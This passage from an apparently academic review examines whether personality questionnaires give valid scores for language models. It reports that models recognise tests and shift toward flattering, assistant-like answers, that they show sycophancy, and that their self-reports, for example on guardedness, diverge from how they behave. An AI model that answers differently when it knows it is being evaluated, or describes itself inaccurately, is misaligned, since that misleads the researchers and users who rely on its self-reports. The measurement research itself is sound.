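The models seem to have responded to signs of a personality test. When given five random questions from a test, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized it as a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single question by about as much as presenting five questions together did.

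GPT-4's scores moved by an average of 0.81 points with the standard items, but by only 0.38 when Salecha and colleagues reversed every item with negations. They concluded that acquiescence could not be the whole explanation. They were right, because a rise in agreement alone would have made the model look worse on four of the five traits in the reversed version.

It is less clear why the effect halved. With all items forward-keyed, the scores moved by an average of 0.76 points. If agreement bias also rose with the number of questions, it would add to desirability on four traits and work against it on neuroticism, and reversing the items would swap these effects. The average movement would then be d + 0.6b with forward-keyed items and d − 0.6b with reversed items, where d and b now stand for the rises in desirability and agreement bias. This gives d = 0.57 and b = 0.32. But GPT-4 would also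 have produced half the movement, with no change in agreement bias, if it had missed the negation in a quarter of the reversed items.

One way to separate desirability from the trait is to write items whose appeal does not follow their keying. The table gives examples for conscientiousness, with the average answers of a model that has a trait of 3.4, a desirability effect of 0.8 and no agreement bias:

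| | Agreeing looks good | Agreeing looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | "I finish what I start": 4.2 | "I fuss over small details": 2.6 |
| Reverse-keyed | "I gladly drop a plan for a better one": 3.4 | "I forget appointments": 1.8 |

An ordinary scale consists mostly of items like "I finish what I start" and "I forget appointments", and would give this model a trait score of 4.2. All four averages together give

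θ = 3 + (4.2 + 2.6 − 3.4 − 1.8)/4 = 3.4

d = (4.2 − 2.6 + 3.4 − 1.8)/4 = 0.8.

Unflattering statements that still measure the trait are hard to find. "I fuss over small details", for example, might measure anxiety instead. Forced choice between equally attractive statements avoids this problem but has the scoring difficulties described earlier.

Okada and colleagues instructed nine models to make a good impression, which tests how easily a score can move. They calculated the effect by dividing the average shift in score by the standard deviation of the shifts across simulated people. A large effect can therefore come from a large shift or from a small one that was nearly the same for everyone. An average shift of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect of 2, as does a shift of 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5. A small effect is also ambiguous, because a model that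 already gives flattering answers when told to be honest has little room to improve them.

### Recognizing the test and repeating its wording

Recognizing what an item measures does not by itself make an answer wrong, since a person can also tell that "I am talkative" measures talkativeness. Recognition becomes a rival explanation for the model's answers if the model identifies the trait and then gives the answer that suits an assistant.

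Song and colleagues asked seven models whether each item measured a given value or trait. On four established questionnaires, the average F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. On scenarios from Value Portrait, a collection of real requests for advice and information with five possible replies to each, the average was 0.09. One scenario, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, relates to agreeableness but contains no obvious word for it.

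The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of two questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation in item scores that the trait labels explained fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, and it fell in five of the eight models. Recognizable wording therefore accounts for a good part of the consistency on the first questionnaire and perhaps some of it on the second. But the new version of "is talkative" also makes a stronger claim, which many talkative people would reject. Giving both versions of the questionnaires to people would show how much the rewriting itself lowers consistency.

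Instruction tuning seems to make models rely more on these cues. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the explained share on the original values items from 0.42 to 0.61, but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten ones. The effect was smaller on the rewritten items in all four pairs. The p-value was 0.0625, or 1/16, the lowest a one-sided test can give with four pairs.

Similar wording can also make a model's answers consistent even if the model doesn't recognize the trait. Suppose a scale has five near-copies of "I worry a lot" and five near-copies of "I stay calm". A program picks one random answer from 1 to 5 for each phrase and repeats it for all the copies. Its two answers will differ 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the shuffle test gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008, because it treats all ten answers as independent when only two were chosen independently.

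This program responds to the text in a trivial way, but its apparent anxiety or calm is pure chance. A researcher can guard against such results by shuffling groups of similar items as units. With only two groups, no result would be significant, so the questionnaire needs many items that express the trait in different words. A text-embedding model can help find the groups. In tests by Song and colleagues, one such model matched 77% to 81% of the established items to the right value or trait from their wording alone.

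### A trained or assigned character

Developers train models to present themselves as helpful assistants, and a model may describe that character consistently without behaving that way. Song and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with the probability that a model assigned to each reply in Value Portrait. After instruction tuning, scores on socially approved values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching probabilities rose in seven and fell in five.

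Tuning changed which replies the models favored, in similar ways across the four pairs of base and tuned models. But the values that became stronger or weaker in the replies were not the ones that did so on the questionnaire. A model's self-description can therefore be a real, repeatable result of training and still be a poor guide to its other output.

Prompts can also assign a character. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as a person over 80, the models' questionnaire answers shifted in much the same direction as the differences between older people and others in the European Social Survey, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). The shifts in which replies the models favored had a similarity of only 0.05 to those human differences. Across eight such personas, the similarity averaged 0.60 for questionnaire answers and −0.03 for favored replies. The questionnaire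 shifts were also more than three times as large as the human differences.

A model playing a role would easily beat a response-style baseline, because it has to read each item to answer in character. To detect role-play, a researcher can change the assigned character and check whether the model's behavior changes along with its answers. For trained self-description, the closest equivalent test is to compare a model before and after tuning.

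### Whether the scores predict conduct

The replies in Value Portrait also provide a rough test of whether questionnaire scores predict a model's replies. Song and colleagues ranked the values or traits within each model, once by questionnaire score and once by reply probability. The two rankings correlated at 0.31 for values and 0.26 for the Big Five, whereas long and short questionnaires about the same subject correlated at 0.74 and 0.77. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the replies they identified with.

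The replies are a noisy measure, though. Even when people rated how well each reply matched their own thinking, the reply's value labels explained only 8% of the variation in their ratings. The probability a model assigns to a prewritten reply also depends on the reply's length and phrasing, although correcting for length did not close the gap.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests whether the problem lies in using human questionnaires. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, wrote items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers, along with 20 everyday requests that invite those behaviors. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times. Then 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies, and three language models rated all of them. These are the correlations across models:

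| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the most informative case, because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. People could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. But with only 25 models, the interval around that figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12).

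Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have called that scale valid. The difference between the correlations was significant at p = 0.04, but without correction for testing several traits, so the finding needs replication.

A weak correlation with conduct does not prove that there is no trait, because response style can hide one. If agreement bias is unrelated to both trait and conduct, a scale with only forward-keyed items will show a correlation of

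r·√(Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + Var(b))),

where r is the correlation between the trait itself and conduct. With a bias share of 80%, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.22. Researchers should therefore measure agreement bias before they conclude that a model's self-knowledge is poor.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection, and fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism.

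Response styles could also produce this apparent evidence of coherent attitudes, because it comes only from comparing questionnaires with each other. A habit of agreeing could produce the link between authority and benevolent sexism, but it would not make fairness and hostile sexism move in opposite directions. A preference for socially acceptable answers would, because endorsing fairness and rejecting sexism are both acceptable.

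The comparison with behavior was much less favorable. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behavior. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but often described women as warm and caring in its letters, a stereotype that can hurt job applicants.

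Model size may explain part of the negative correlation for racism. Within families, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but made more biased housing recommendations. Scores and behavior could therefore correlate negatively across the whole panel even if they correlated positively among models of similar size. The study also used only one behavioral task per attitude, so it gives stronger evidence against these particular predictions than against others.

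### Asking and acting in separate conversations

People's broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly, so it is fairer to ask a model about the action itself. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this with 11 models and four tasks. One of their statements was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated answers with behavior within each model. The last column shows how well behavior in the same conversation as the questionnaire predicted behavior in a separate one:

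| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result shows that a questionnaire can itself produce agreement between a model's answers and its behavior. When the questions stayed in the conversation, they influenced the behavior that followed. In separate conversations, the models behaved differently and the correlation disappeared. Separate conversations are the more relevant test because users don't ordinarily give a model a questionnaire first. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive overall correlation in that test.

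The negative result for implicit bias was stable, with models making more stereotyped associations in settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But anyone who took the stated intention at face value would wrongly expect fewer stereotyped associations.

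Big Five scores did not usefully predict behavior, even within one conversation. Of 88 correlations with behavior, three were significant, fewer than the about four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. Assigning personas made the models' self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make their behavior match those self-reports.

These experiments compare one output with another. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues later intervened inside four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers (a direction) to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. If a single risk-taking trait controlled both the models' self-reports and their behavior, one direction should change both.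 They used random directions of the same strength as the control.

Directions built from descriptions of risk-takers or of broad personality types changed self-reports more than the control did in 31 of 40 tests. In another 40 tests, on two gambling tasks, they never changed choices more than the control did. Directions built from a model's own cautious and risky choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but changed self-reports only weakly.

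Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks in a task changed both the risk-taking a model reported and the risks it took. But much of the effect on behavior came from components linked to things like quantities, task wording and answer format, and only 32% of it remained after the researchers removed them. By combining directions, they could also make a model report more risk-taking while it took fewer risks, or the reverse.

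Steering shows that self-report and behavior can diverge, but not how often they do so in normal use, and larger models may differ. The study also raises doubts about whether these models have a general tendency to take risks, because a direction built from choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If they have no such tendency, no questionnaire could measure one, however well it controlled for response style.

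### The case for valid scores

The strongest positive evidence comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), which gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models under varied prompts. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, but at about zero for the Llama 2 base models.

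Pure noise cannot produce a correlation of 0.90, and a general response style would also have made scores for different traits correlate. In GPT-4o, such scores did correlate, at about 0.4 in absolute value, but much less strongly than scores for the same trait. Desirability and real connections between the traits could each explain some of that 0.4.

The researchers also assigned each of four models personalities at nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high on a trait, and had the models write social media posts. Software then estimated personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts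 real-world behavior.

However, the same personality prompts shaped both the answers and the posts. If the prompt were the only connection between answers and posts, their correlation should be roughly the product of each one's correlation with the prompted level. The prompted level correlated with the posts at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model, and with the questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more in nearly all the models tested. Taking 0.9 and 0.75 as typical values gives 0.68, almost exactly the correlation the researchers found between answers and posts. Including extreme personalities also increases such correlations, so the comparison with ordinary people is not quite fair.

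These results support the narrower claim that a questionnaire can recover a personality assigned to a capable model, and that this personality carries over into the model's writing. A developer could use the questionnaire to check whether a character prompt has worked. The results do not show that the same questionnaire reveals what the model is like without the prompt, or that the assigned personality will affect choices as well as style. A direct test would hold the prompted personality constant and check whether the remaining differences in scores still predicted differences in the posts.

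The table sets out how far each kind of result narrows the possibilities:

| Finding | Explanation ruled out | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| The score does not differ from the baseline | None | Response style, a moderate trait, denial of both opposites, too few items |
| The score differs from that of every constant respondent | One answer repeated throughout | Random answers, other response styles, any effect of content |
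| The model passes a shuffle test with varied items in random order | Answering without regard to content | Desirability, test recognition, trained self-description, role-play, a trait |
| The score holds when an item's appeal does not follow its keying | Preference for good-looking answers as the whole explanation | Test recognition, trained self-description, role-play, a trait |
| The score also holds when the items are hard to recognize | Reliance on obvious trait words | Trained self-description, role-play, a trait |
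| The score predicts behavior in the same conversation | Answers unrelated to behavior in that setting | Influence of the questionnaire on behavior, a shared prompt, a trait |
| The score predicts behavior in separate conversations without an assigned persona | Influence of earlier answers, an assigned role | A common cause such as model size, a habit specific to one task, a trait |
| The score predicts behavior across several kinds of task, among models of similar size | A habit specific to one task, model size | Other common effects of training, a general trait |
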